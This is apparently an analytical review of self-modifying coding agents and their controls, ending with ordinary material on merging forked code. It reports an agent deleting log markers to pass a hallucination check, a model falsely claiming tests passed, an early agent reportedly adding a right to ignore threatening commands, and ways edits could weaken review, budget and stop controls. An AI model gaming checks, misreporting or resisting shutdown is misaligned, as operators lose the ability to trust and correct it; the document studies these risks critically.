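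The changes were ordinary engineering. Some let the file editor show selected lines and replace a single passage. Another made the agent try again if its patch was empty or touched only test files, and a later one let it make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two versions that scored lower than their parents, which the archive was designed to allow.

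Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed editor: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edit the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

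Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. In another version, the agents improved at coding but the starting agent kept making all the edits. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the gain required no improvement in the editor.

The other 11 points suggest that the evolved agents were also better at editing themselves. So does the share of child agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed editor. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without self-improvement cost about $10,000 for the same number of rounds. The paper reports the spread across repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

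The greedy version imitates *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, which describes an agent that solves coding problems and edits its own codebase. That agent builds on its best version and has no branching archive, so it doesn't return to weaker ones. The result in the table favours branching, but the developers of the branching method compared it with their own imitation of the rival method.

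Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 36.8% with the same model, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent, and the difference was about as small with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, which the SWE-bench result supports, but this overstates the Polyglot result.

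### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool results. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

To measure the fault, the researchers had the agent's program write special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.

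One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem of invented tool results. Another reached the perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy, so the check found nothing even though the model could still invent tool results.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents while they edited themselves, because such tricks were more common when the agents could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough. The score can be written as

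S = C(L(a))

where a is what the agent does, L is the log its program writes and C is the check. The researchers protected C, but L was part of the code that the agent was free to edit. An agent in that position can raise S by behaving better or by changing what the log contains, and selection on S rewards both equally.

An agent that controls anything its evaluator reads can therefore influence the evaluation. In this case, the sandbox could have recorded the tool calls from outside the agent's code, much as Ouroboros protects its launcher. A person reading the diff would also have had a good chance of noticing the deleted lines. The case is a single agent from one run of 150 rounds, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that an agent can disable a check without a hidden motive, because a search that keeps high-scoring edits can find such an edit by trial and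 error.

Cheating was also possible in the main experiments, because the diagnosing model had access to the benchmark's private tests and could in principle have suggested an edit that contained the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own diagnosis step, which people designed for coding. Its design also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, because editing itself is a coding task, but it would be a poor assumption for an agent that writes poetry.

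*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and it may edit anything in the program, including itself. The system keeps the archive and fixed rules for choosing parents and scoring children, although a preliminary experiment let agents change how parents are chosen.

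On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 0.142 to 0.307. Hyperagents, the more general design, therefore roughly matched the original at coding without coding-specific instructions.

The largest improvement was in paper review, where the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a fixed reviewing agent designed by people. The first agent scored 0.0 because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The 0.710 is the median of five runs, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.590 to 0.750, includes the fixed agent's score.

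The older Darwin Gödel Machine, in its original form, had a median score of 0.0 on paper review. After people rewrote its diagnosis step for the task, it scored 0.590. The hyperagents did at least as well without anyone customising them, though their lead over the customised version isn't statistically significant. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the meta agent in its initial form, the median was again 0.0.

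One edited meta agent wrote itself a program to track scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions about them. In that memory, it recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that generation 64 was less accurate but better balanced, so the next version should combine the two. The source code edit had created a memory that guided later edits, and someone checking only the code would have missed the memory's role.

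### Comparing attempts before editing

Most earlier systems show the editor one failed attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell a general weakness from bad luck. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. The editor may see the same agent's attempts at two tasks and look for a recurring fault, or it may see two agents from different branches attempt the same task. If one of them succeeded, the other tries to work out what the successful agent did differently and writes its own version of that behaviour, without copying the code.

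The comparisons use attempts already in the archive, so they require no extra testing. The system also gives more weight to tasks that some agent has failed, which makes different branches more likely to attempt the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its program, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a 20% chance of picking the faulty one. If a second failed task shares only the faulty part and one other with the first, two candidates remain and the chance rises to 50%. If the editor repairs the faulty part 80% of the time after picking it, its overall chance of a successful repair rises from 16% to 40%.

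The argument depends on both failures having the same cause. If the causes differ, the overlap may contain neither fault. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which their system did better, but they chose the size of the diagnostic advantage beforehand. The simulation therefore shows how much an improvement in diagnosis would help, but not whether a language model diagnoses better when it is shown two attempts.

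The benchmark results are more direct evidence. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, higher than the much larger GPT-5's score on a public leaderboard. GPT-5 presumably didn't have a harness evolved for these exercises, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of the harness than for the strength of the small model. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although that figure includes whatever DeepSeek could already do with the original harness.

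### Letting the evaluator change

All these systems score their agents with a fixed test, but for some work, such as writing a research paper, no fixed test can score the result directly. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. The search runs in epochs. The objective can change only between epochs, so the system compares all the candidates within an epoch by the same standard.

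On tasks with known correct answers, the evolved evaluator adds a second signal to the usual test. Coding agents evolved this way outperformed a baseline with a fixed objective on both coding benchmarks in the paper. The search can also include what a fixed objective can't express, such as tasks that get harder as the agents improve or a penalty that an adversary tries to trigger.

This could help with tricks like the deleted markers, because a later evaluator could learn to detect them. It could also make matters worse, because an evaluator may drift away from what people want as agents learn to score well on it. Scores from different epochs aren't directly comparable, so a rising score over the whole run would be weak evidence of progress. Operators would need a fixed test that neither the agents nor the evaluators influence.

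### Improving without benchmark scores

By contrast, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) removes the benchmark from the self-improvement loop. In each generation of its system, ELITE ("Explore-then-Integrate"), a model reads the agent's current source code and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent, to produce seven different children.

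At this stage, ELITE reads the code of the children, whereas other systems would score them. It judges which of the new mechanisms work together, duplicate each other or conflict, then writes a single new version that contains a compatible set. In one case, the new version made the agent read a command's complete output and report whether the command succeeded, two changes that had come from different children.

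ELITE is "evaluation-free" only in the sense that it doesn't measure how well the candidates solve tasks. A child still has to compile, load and pass basic checks of its structure, and the combined version must also get through a short trial run. If it fails, the old version stays.

The comparison below used DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. One of the rival systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parent agents based on how well their descendants perform. Both rivals got their feedback from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

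| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts used as feedback | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The first column overstates the two rivals' performance, because the final scores come from the same 60 tasks that guided their search. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had used, the rivals hardly improved on the starting agent. This suggests that much of their gain was specific to those 60 tasks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did worse than its rivals on the tasks they had used and better on the others, by 3 to 11 points.

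One further experiment supports this reading. When Ren, Rong and colleagues had ELITE test its seven children and keep the best instead of combining them, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but the score on Polyglot fell to 62.0%, below the starting agent's. This was a single run on small sets of tasks, though it fits the general worry about selecting hard on one test.

Removing the basic checks had a much larger effect. The final agent scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, compared with 62.7% for the starting agent. An agent can apparently do without a measure of how good its changes are, as long as it can check that they work.

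Keeping benchmark scores out of ELITE's decisions also has a drawback. In one run, two of the five updates it accepted lowered the agent's score, and it had no way to detect this. Researchers found out only because they measured every version afterwards. An operator could also withhold the scores from the agent and use them to decide which version to deploy. The agent would then have much less opportunity to adapt to the test.

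### Do the gains compound?

In Yampolskiy's strong recursive self-improvement, each round of changes helps the next. A rising benchmark score doesn't establish this, because an agent can get better at solving tasks without getting better at making changes that raise an agent's score. For example, an agent that starts checking its answers twice may well become better at its tasks but no better at finding its own weaknesses.

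The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes a step towards separating an agent's own performance from that of its descendants. It uses a measure that Ren and colleagues, in their survey, call clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 40 of 60 tasks but its descendants solved only 20 of 100, while agent B solved 30 of 60 and its descendants 70 of 100. A performs better on its own, but its clade has 60 successes in 160 attempts and B's has 100, so the system would usually build on B.

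Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measure the improver more directly. They freeze a meta agent, give it a starting task agent and let it produce up to k new versions. They choose the best version on separate validation tasks, and the metric imp@k is its test score minus the starting agent's. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them 50 rounds on a new task, which was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

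| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Among these systems, this is the best evidence that an agent has become better at making improvements and that the skill isn't tied to one task. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the starting agent again scored 0.0 due to its output format, so some of the 0.630 reflects the meta agent having learned to fix formats.

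The transfer experiment shows that the improver got better at improving agents once, but it doesn't show that improvement accelerates. Let g_0 be the gain that the original improver achieves from a given starting agent in a given number of rounds, and let g_1 and g_2 be the gains of the next two improvers under the same conditions. The experiment shows that g_1 is greater than g_0. Acceleration would also require g_2 − g_1 to be greater than g_1 − g_0, and the experiment didn't measure g_2.

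In a longer run, the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience scored 0.640 at grading and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The experience seems to have provided a head start, which the others had mostly made up by the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that progress gets harder at higher scores, so a small difference in score could hide a larger one in ability. That may be true, but it is a reason to use a harder test rather than evidence of compounding.

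In one ELITE run, returns appear to diminish. The first accepted update took the agent from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added 5.0 points. Progress was more even in another run, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and a better starting harness. The total gain was 1.6 points after the first accepted version, 8.3 after the third and 11.6 after the sixth. Neither run shows clear acceleration, and with 60 tasks, each extra success adds 1.7 points.

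All of these systems also leave the model unchanged, so the same model has to find the fault, write the repair and then use it. A better harness can give the model more attempts, clearer information and better tools, but it can't help if the model still doesn't understand the bug. In the ELITE results, DeepSeek solved 60.0% of the tasks and Qwen 33.3% with the same starting harness. Ten generations of self-improvement added 25.6 points for DeepSeek and 12.3 for Qwen, so Qwen still finished well below DeepSeek's starting score.

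It is hard to know how close any of these agents is to its model's limit. A small model reached 93.3% on Polyglot, which suggests that a poor harness can leave much of a model's ability unused and that the limit may be higher than people assume. Retraining the model could raise the limit, but none of these experiments included retraining.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept their tasks, scoring and models fixed, and they write that their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang similarly judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong kind. The transfer experiment shows that an improver can get better and take its skill to a new task, which narrows the disagreement but doesn't overturn that judgement. It remains unproven that an improver can keep getting better, in steps that don't shrink, while its model stays the same.

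## A deployed agent that rewrites itself: the Ouroboros case

Ouroboros changes itself while it works and talks with people. A panel of language models reads each proposed edit and can block it, and no benchmark score determines which edits Ouroboros keeps. The Darwin Gödel Machine and related systems change themselves in the laboratory, where a benchmark scores the versions and researchers examine the results.

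### What the agent can edit

The first Ouroboros ran in February 2026 on Google Colab, a service that runs code in the cloud, and people talked to it through Telegram. Razzhigaev and colleagues have since turned it into a desktop application with three parts. The launcher, which the agent can't change, starts and stops the other processes. A Git repository holds the program, including the code that assembles the context, calls the models and runs the tools. A data folder holds the agent's memory, logs and spending record.

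The agent may edit the repository within limits the owner sets by choosing one of three modes. Under "free evolution", which the owner can switch on and off, the agent treats improving its program as a task in itself, and finishing one round can schedule the next. Otherwise, the agent changes its program to fix faults exposed by ordinary work or conversation.

### From a proposed change to running code

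The guard against duplicate messages is a change of the second kind. An edit like this has to go through six steps before it affects anyone.

1. *Preliminary checks.* Ordinary code, with no model involved, checks the version number, the data boundaries and the size of the program.
2. *First fingerprint.* The harness computes a fingerprint of the diff.
3. *Review.* Several models read the diff together with the agent's constitution, which is the standard they judge it by. If too few of them return a verdict, the harness can't record the change as approved.
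4. *Second fingerprint.* The harness computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if the diff has changed.
5. *Commit.* The change enters the repository under a new version number, so anyone with access can inspect or reverse it later.
6. *Restart.* The new version has to pass health checks, and a crash triggers a return to the previous version.

Other processes may be running during the review. Without the second fingerprint, a helper agent could edit the same file after the reviewers had read it, and the harness would commit code that nobody had reviewed.

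*Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a loop in which a proposal can continue after rejection. The harness records the reviewers' objections, and the agent starts again from them.

Another of the owner's settings, the context mode, determines how much the reviewers see. In "max" mode, a further model reviews the change against the whole repository. In "low" mode, the harness skips this step and relies on the diff review. For example, the duplicate guard might change a function to return nothing when a message has already gone out. The diff may look correct, but another file might treat the empty result as an error and send the message again. A reviewer who sees only the diff is unlikely to notice this. The harness stores the mode with each reviewed change, so an operator can at least find out later which kind of review the change received.

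### 161 days in public

The longest-running public copy of Ouroboros is called Hope. It ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026, mostly under free evolution, and talked with people through six channels and email.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Public messages handled | 222,474 |
| Voice calls | 3,166 |
| Emails | 5,507 |
| Spending on models | $110,600 |
| Published code | 175,755 lines |
| Self-modification commits | 1,085 |
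| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Reviewed attempts at self-modification | 1,522 |
| Share of recent attempts that review blocked | 63.5% |

Hope modified itself almost seven times a day and spent about $690 a day. That is about $102 per commit, but this figure overstates the cost of self-modification because the same money also paid for hundreds of thousands of messages.

At seven commits a day and 15 minutes per commit, a person would need less than two hours a day to check every change the models had approved. The earlier studies of approval fatigue give reason to doubt that this person would stay attentive for 161 days, but the number of commits alone doesn't rule out human review.

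The 94.2% figure measures who wrote the changes, not who thought of them. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, people expose faults and make proposals, and the agent chooses which ones to pursue, as in the duplicate-message repair. Without those people, Hope might have kept sending some messages twice, since a program with no sign of a second message has no obvious reason to look for one. The deployment is therefore evidence about an agent with some 3,600 unpaid testers, and a copy with a single user might find far fewer of its own faults.

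Hope also keeps a register of recurring failures. Each entry lists a type of error, how often it has happened, its cause and a lasting fix. The aim is to fix the whole type rather than patch each instance. By August the register had 40 types and 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 per type. Some of those recurrences must have come before the fix, so the total doesn't show that the fixes failed. Counting only the recurrences after each fix would be a good test of whether Hope's self-modification works, without the need for a benchmark.

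### How much the review catches

A block rate of 63.5% shows that the panel doesn't approve changes automatically, but it's harder to reconcile with the other totals. If reviewers had blocked 63.5% of all 1,522 attempts, about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. The reviewers may have been more lenient earlier on. Some commits may also have skipped review, which the rules allow when the agent restores an earlier approved version. The two totals also come from different records and may have been counted differently.

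The block rate also doesn't measure how many bad changes got through. Strict reviewers would produce a high rate, but so would an agent that writes poor code or submits the same change repeatedly. By the formula given earlier for repeated requests to a person, at least one of three submissions would pass 74% of the time. Resubmission is harmless if the agent has fixed the problem, which is what review is for, but it's a weakness if the agent only rewords the change until the panel accepts it. To tell which happened, someone would have to compare the rejected diffs with the versions that later passed.

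Several reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three models misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that half of each model's misses are faults that every model misses, perhaps because they all learned from similar code. These make up 10% of all faults. Each model still misses 20% overall, so it misses about 11% of the remaining faults, and the chance that all three miss a given fault becomes

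0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

The panel now misses more than 12 times as many faults, although no individual reviewer has become worse. These numbers are invented, but Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can share blind spots with the agent that wrote the change. Hidden malicious code may be one such blind spot, since models often accepted it in the tool experiments described earlier.

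The panel may also be less varied than it appears. In the May 2026 version, when the owner has access to only one company's models, the harness can fill the panel's three places with the agent's main model once and a lighter model twice. If the owner has chosen the same model as both the main and the lighter one, the model that wrote the duplicate guard would review it three times. Repeated reviews can still catch a careless slip, because a model's answers vary from run to run, but they're unlikely to correct a misunderstanding that the model has every time.

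The program's size is becoming a problem for review as well. Ouroboros has a command, /review, that sends all its code, prompts and documentation and its core memory to one model to read at once. In the May version, the harness blocks the review if the total exceeds about 850,000 tokens. Hope's published code had reached 175,755 lines by August. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about 1.8 million tokens, more than twice the limit. Hope has its own versions and may have a different limit by now, but a program that grows this quickly will eventually be too large for any reviewer to read at once. Reviewers then have to rely on summaries or on selected files, which the agent's own code may choose.

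### Reading the benchmark results

Ouroboros, using Anthropic's Opus 5 model, scored 86.74% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, and 90.69% on OSWorld-Verified, where an agent operates ordinary desktop software. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that both scores, and the CL-Bench score discussed in the section on memory, are the best to date.

The tests used frozen copies of the program with evolution switched off, while Hope continued on a separate line of versions, so none of these scores measures live self-modification. Freezing the copies was sensible, because a program that changes during a test doesn't have a single score. Self-modification helped produce the tested program, but people also built the first version and wrote some of the later commits. The scores don't show how much self-modification contributed. To isolate its contribution, researchers could run Hope's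 versions from February, April and August on the same tasks with the same model.

The model also accounts for much of any score. A record set with Opus 5 could reflect a better harness or simply a better model than earlier entrants had. The comparison on SWE-bench Pro avoids this problem because Ouroboros and Codex both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Any difference between their results was too small to separate from chance. So, in the one comparison that holds the model fixed, the self-developed harness did about as well as one that a large company's engineers had built. That is a considerable achievement for a small project, but it isn't evidence that self-modification leads to a better coding agent.

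This comparison also needed correcting, because the names of SWE-bench Pro tasks reveal which commit contains the official fix, and both agents sometimes found the answer through web searches or the project's history. The researchers removed every task on which either agent had reached the official solution. This reversed their interpretation of the gap in the raw totals, which is a reason to distrust small differences on this benchmark. Some of its tasks are also defective.

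All the figures come from the developers, and as Vaughan points out, self-reported results are hard to verify. Outsiders can start from Razzhigaev's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, which lists the matched SWE-bench Pro runs and the records of the CL-Bench runs. The deployment is harder to check because Hope's private conversations aren't published and there is only one Hope. A second copy with the same starting code might have developed quite differently.

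Running the benchmarks also exposed faults that might matter more to an operator than the scores. During development for OSWorld, resetting a virtual machine gave it a new address, but part of the harness kept using the old one, so concurrent processes could act on the wrong machine. The harness now announces and verifies the address after each reset. In older runs of GAIA, a test of general assistants, the agent inherited the operator's home folder, and repeated attempts could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Later versions give the agent separate folders, but according to the paper, complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than a rule about where files go.

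### The constitution

Ouroboros's constitution has principles numbered from 0 to 12, two of which have since been absorbed into others. The first five form a core that the agent can't delete or demote. Principle 3, for example, requires several models to review self-modifications, and Principle 4 permits the agent to rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile. Other principles are closer to engineering advice, such as the requirement that every module have a reason to exist.

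Principle 0 concerns the agent's agency, and its wording appears to have changed. The project's May summary reads "Not a tool — a becoming personality" and gives this principle priority over the others in any conflict. The August version still describes an agent rather than a passive tool, but it says that agency gives no right to bypass review and that the operator can still shut down, roll back or replace the agent. The May summary is only one line, so the full text may have contained similar limits. Still, a principle that overrides all the others should state the operator's authority explicitly.

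According to unverified posts about the first version in February, the agent added to its constitution a right to ignore human commands that threatened its existence, then refused to remove it. The current write protection would block such an edit by the agent's ordinary tools, but a model could still argue that a harmful action is consistent with every principle. The constitution is therefore best seen as a guide for the agent and a standard for its reviewers, and the operator's authority has to rest on something else.

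### Controls outside the editable code

Hope's emergency stop is a command, /panic, that halts every process. The harness handles it before the message reaches the agent, so stopping does not depend on the model's compliance. Commands about the budget and the choice of models travel through an authenticated channel, so someone in a public chat cannot raise the spending limit by claiming to be the operator. The limit is enforced from outside the agent.

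The location matters because, if the stop command went through the same code as other messages, the agent could block it without wanting to avoid shutdown. Hope has changed that code to deal with duplicates, and a slightly different guard might discard any incoming message identical to a recent one. If the operator sent /panic, saw no effect and sent it again, the guard would drop the second command. The change would have been a reasonable repair, and reviewers looking for duplicate messages might well have approved it.

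The same argument applies to the budget. If the agent's own code adds up its spending, an edit that leaves out the cost of failed calls lets the agent spend more than the operator intended. An edit can also weaken every later review by shortening the reviewers' instructions or dropping a file from what they see. Protecting the final check isn't enough when the agent controls what reaches it, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted markers.

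Ouroboros separates the stop and the budget from the agent more clearly than it separates review. The May documentation lists the review code among the agent's core files, not with the launcher. A fixed sandbox blocks writes to critical files and may also cover the review code, but the constitution allows the review rules to change and requires models to review any plan to alter their bounds. The reviewers would then decide how strict future reviewers should be. Each relaxation might seem reasonable, yet the panel could end up much weaker than the one the operator started with.

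An automatic test fails if the program contains more than a set number of functions, which helps keep it small enough to review. New code pushed the program past the original limit of 1,731, and Razzhigaev and colleagues list a new limit of 2,000 in a release dated 5 May. Developers often adjust such limits, and the new code may have been worth adding. But a limit that rises whenever the program reaches it does little to keep the program small, and a spending cap raised in the same way would not control spending.

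Another control can weaken without any edit to the code. When the agent uses a tool that no fixed rule covers, a cheap model checks whether the action seems safe. If the harness can't reach a suitable model, it shows a warning and lets the action proceed. This could happen if the owner switched to a checking model from a company they had no access key for, and had no local model as a substitute. The fixed sandbox still applies. But if the agent is working unattended and nobody reads the warning, the action proceeds without this check, so blocking it would be safer.

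Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded episode in which the agent resisted shutdown by the operator. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one agent, and they don't say how many shutdowns there were. The stop command also bypasses the model, so the agent had little opportunity to resist. The result is therefore better evidence that the shutdown mechanism works than that the agent is willing to be stopped.

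In another episode, a near-total deletion of uncommitted files during self-directed work triggered a rescue mechanism that Hope had built earlier, and the mechanism ran before an operator reset. Saving work that is about to disappear is normally useful, and nothing suggests that Hope built the mechanism to defeat the operator. It could still do so, because an operator may reset an agent to get rid of what is in its working folder, and a rescue copy lets the agent bring the unwanted code back. The paper rightly concludes that the agent's recovery features may evolve, but that a supervisor outside them must always be able to halt, replace or roll back the system. An operator would also want to know where the rescue copies are.

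Vaughan compares these controls unfavourably with those of Codex, which can't modify its own program and relies on a sandbox enforced by the operating system. He's right about the sandbox, as the files on the operator's desktop show. But he says Ouroboros relies on its Git history and constitution for containment, and he gives too little weight to the outside stop and spending limit. He also argues that people review changes to AGENTS.md, Codex's instruction file, whereas models review changes to Ouroboros. But people don't review those changes to AGENTS.md if a team lets an agent commit directly to its repository.

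### Relying on tests instead

The coding agent yoyo-evolve changes its own code without a panel of reviewers. According to its project description, yologdev's *yoyo*, the agent runs about every eight hours, reads its own source code and suggestions from the public, and makes an improvement. Its developer explains in a post on HN Showcase that the agent then builds the program and runs the tests. It commits the change if both succeed and reverts to the earlier version if either fails.

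| | Ouroboros | yoyo-evolve | Codex, as Vaughan describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it edit its own program? | Yes | Yes | No, but it can use plugins |
| What decides whether a change stays | Preliminary checks and a panel of models | A build and a set of tests | People, for changes to its instructions |
| What helps if that check misses a fault | Crash rollback, Git history, an outside stop and a spending limit | Git history | A sandbox enforced by the operating system |

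The cycle is simple, takes few resources, and catches code that looks right but doesn't run, which a panel of readers can miss. Through it, the program grew from 200 lines to more than 100,000 in 107 days and gained over 3,800 tests. Seven of its 14 skills are immutable, including the one that governs how it evolves, and a rules file published with *yoyo-agent 0.1.7* restricts it to modifying its own source code.

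The public has some influence over what the agent works on by voting on suggestions, and the agent prioritizes those with the most support. yologdev presents negative votes as a defence against malicious instructions. They might help with obvious attacks, but a group of accounts could also vote a harmful suggestion up.

The main weakness is that the agent writes its own tests, since by the project's account no person writes any of the code. Suppose the agent decides that its list of forbidden commands is too strict, so it removes an entry and deletes the test for that entry. The remaining tests still pass, and the harness commits the change. A model reviewing the diff would have a fair chance of objecting, because the diff shows both deletions.

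yoyo-evolve does check the quality of its tests with a technique called mutation testing. A tool introduces small errors into the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and sees whether any test fails. If none does, nothing is really testing that line. This finds gaps in the tests, but it takes the current program as its starting point. Once the agent has removed both the forbidden command and its test, there is no line left for the tool to alter.

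## Keeping a modified fork in step with upstream

An agent that has edited its own source code runs on a fork, while the original project keeps publishing updates. The operator can ignore a new release and miss its fixes, install it and lose the agent's edits, or merge the two. An operator who merges them has to do so again for the next release.

Changes to memory, skills and settings mostly avoid this work. Upstream doesn't publish new versions of a user's memory file. If a release changes how the program stores such data, the developers can write one migration that converts it for everybody, which they can't do for a code edit that exists on one person's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state guarded upgrades*, its databases carry version numbers, and its updater won't install a release that supports only formats older than those on disk. A release can still make a skill wrong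 or rename a setting, as in the calendar example.

A fork can diverge far from upstream. protoLabsAI's *Divergence from upstream* (2026) describes a fork of the coding agent qwen-code that by April had 301 commits of its own and lacked 639 of upstream's. The maintainers had deliberately skipped some of the missing commits and hadn't yet looked at others.

### A three-way merge on four lines

Suppose the calendar tool is four lines long. The agent changes the second line so that the tool reads times as Lisbon time. Meanwhile, upstream adds a ten-minute reminder to the fourth line.

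| Common ancestor | Agent's version | Upstream's version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def book(title, time):` | same | same | `def book(title, time):` |
| `start = parse(time, "Berlin")` | `start = parse(time, "Lisbon")` | same | `start = parse(time, "Lisbon")` |
| `check_free(start)` | same | same | `check_free(start)` |
| `add(title, start)` | same | `add(title, start, reminder=10)` | `add(title, start, reminder=10)` |

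Let B be a passage in the common ancestor, L the same passage in the local version and U the passage in upstream's version. The merge follows four rules:

- If L = U, keep it.
- If L = B, only upstream changed the passage, so take U.
- If U = B, only the agent changed it, so take L.
- Otherwise, both changed it in different ways, and the merge stops with a conflict.

The ancestor is essential because a two-way comparison of the agent's version with upstream's shows that the second and fourth lines differ, but not which side changed which line. *Semantic vendoring* (2026) gives the example of a logging line added locally. In a two-way comparison, it looks like a line that upstream has deleted.

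If upstream had also changed the second line, for instance to read the time zone from the user's profile, Git would put both versions in the file between markers and leave a person or a model to choose. This is a textual conflict, which interrupts the work but is at least easy to see.

### When a clean merge breaks the agent

Now suppose that upstream fixes the time-zone fault in a different file, by converting the user's time to Berlin time before calling the calendar tool:

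```
time = to_berlin(time, user.zone)   # "15:00" becomes "16:00"
book(title, time)
```

The agent and upstream have changed different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. The agent's version of the tool then treats "16:00" as Lisbon time, and the 3 pm meeting goes into the calendar an hour late. The agent's test of its patch and upstream's test of the conversion both still pass, because each change is correct by itself. Only a test that follows a booking from the user's message to the calendar would fail.

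*Semantic vendoring* calls this kind of problem a semantic conflict. Some semantic conflicts are easier to find than the calendar fault. For example, if upstream renames a function that the agent's patch calls, the build or the tests will probably fail.

In other cases, nothing is broken but someone has to make a decision. *Changing Devtools Is Cheap. Owning Them Isn’t*, a blog post by an engineer who has maintained an open-source tool for nine years, describes a hypothetical program for viewing diffs. A user's agent has added a "focus mode" that hides mechanical changes. Upstream then updates the program to recognise code that has moved between files. The merge succeeds and everything compiles, but it is unclear whether focus mode should hide a function that has moved and also contains a few real edits. That depends on what the user wants to see, so no test can settle it.

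Cohere's *Automating fork maintenance with AI agents* (2026) reports an upstream update that silently broke one of the company's speech-recognition models. Cohere, an AI company, keeps a fork of vLLM, a program that runs language models. A minor vLLM release upgraded a library, which changed how the speech-recognition model processed the start of its prompt. The model's word error rate rose from about 11.92 to 100. A coding agent traced the cause and restored the normal rate in one session, and Cohere then submitted a proper fix upstream.

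The fork's only change in this example was one line that switched on the test that caught the fault. Upstream had left the test off because Cohere hadn't yet published the model. The fault therefore came from the release rather than a clash with local code, but without the test, the update would have appeared to succeed.

### How NanoClaw updates a modified copy

Users update NanoClaw through a separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, rather than through NanoClaw's own assistant. They open the coding agent in the program's folder and give the command to update. The coding agent resolves conflicts and talks to the user, while a conventional program, the controller, carries out the fixed steps. Because the coding agent is separate from NanoClaw, it still works if the new version doesn't start.

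NanoClaw's documentation and Tessl's *update-nanoclaw*, a copy of the coding agent's instructions, describe the procedure.

1. *Backup.* The controller refuses to begin if there are uncommitted edits. It then creates a backup branch and a tag, which is a label for the current commit.
2. *Staging copy.* The controller makes a second working copy of the code. The assistant keeps running from the first.
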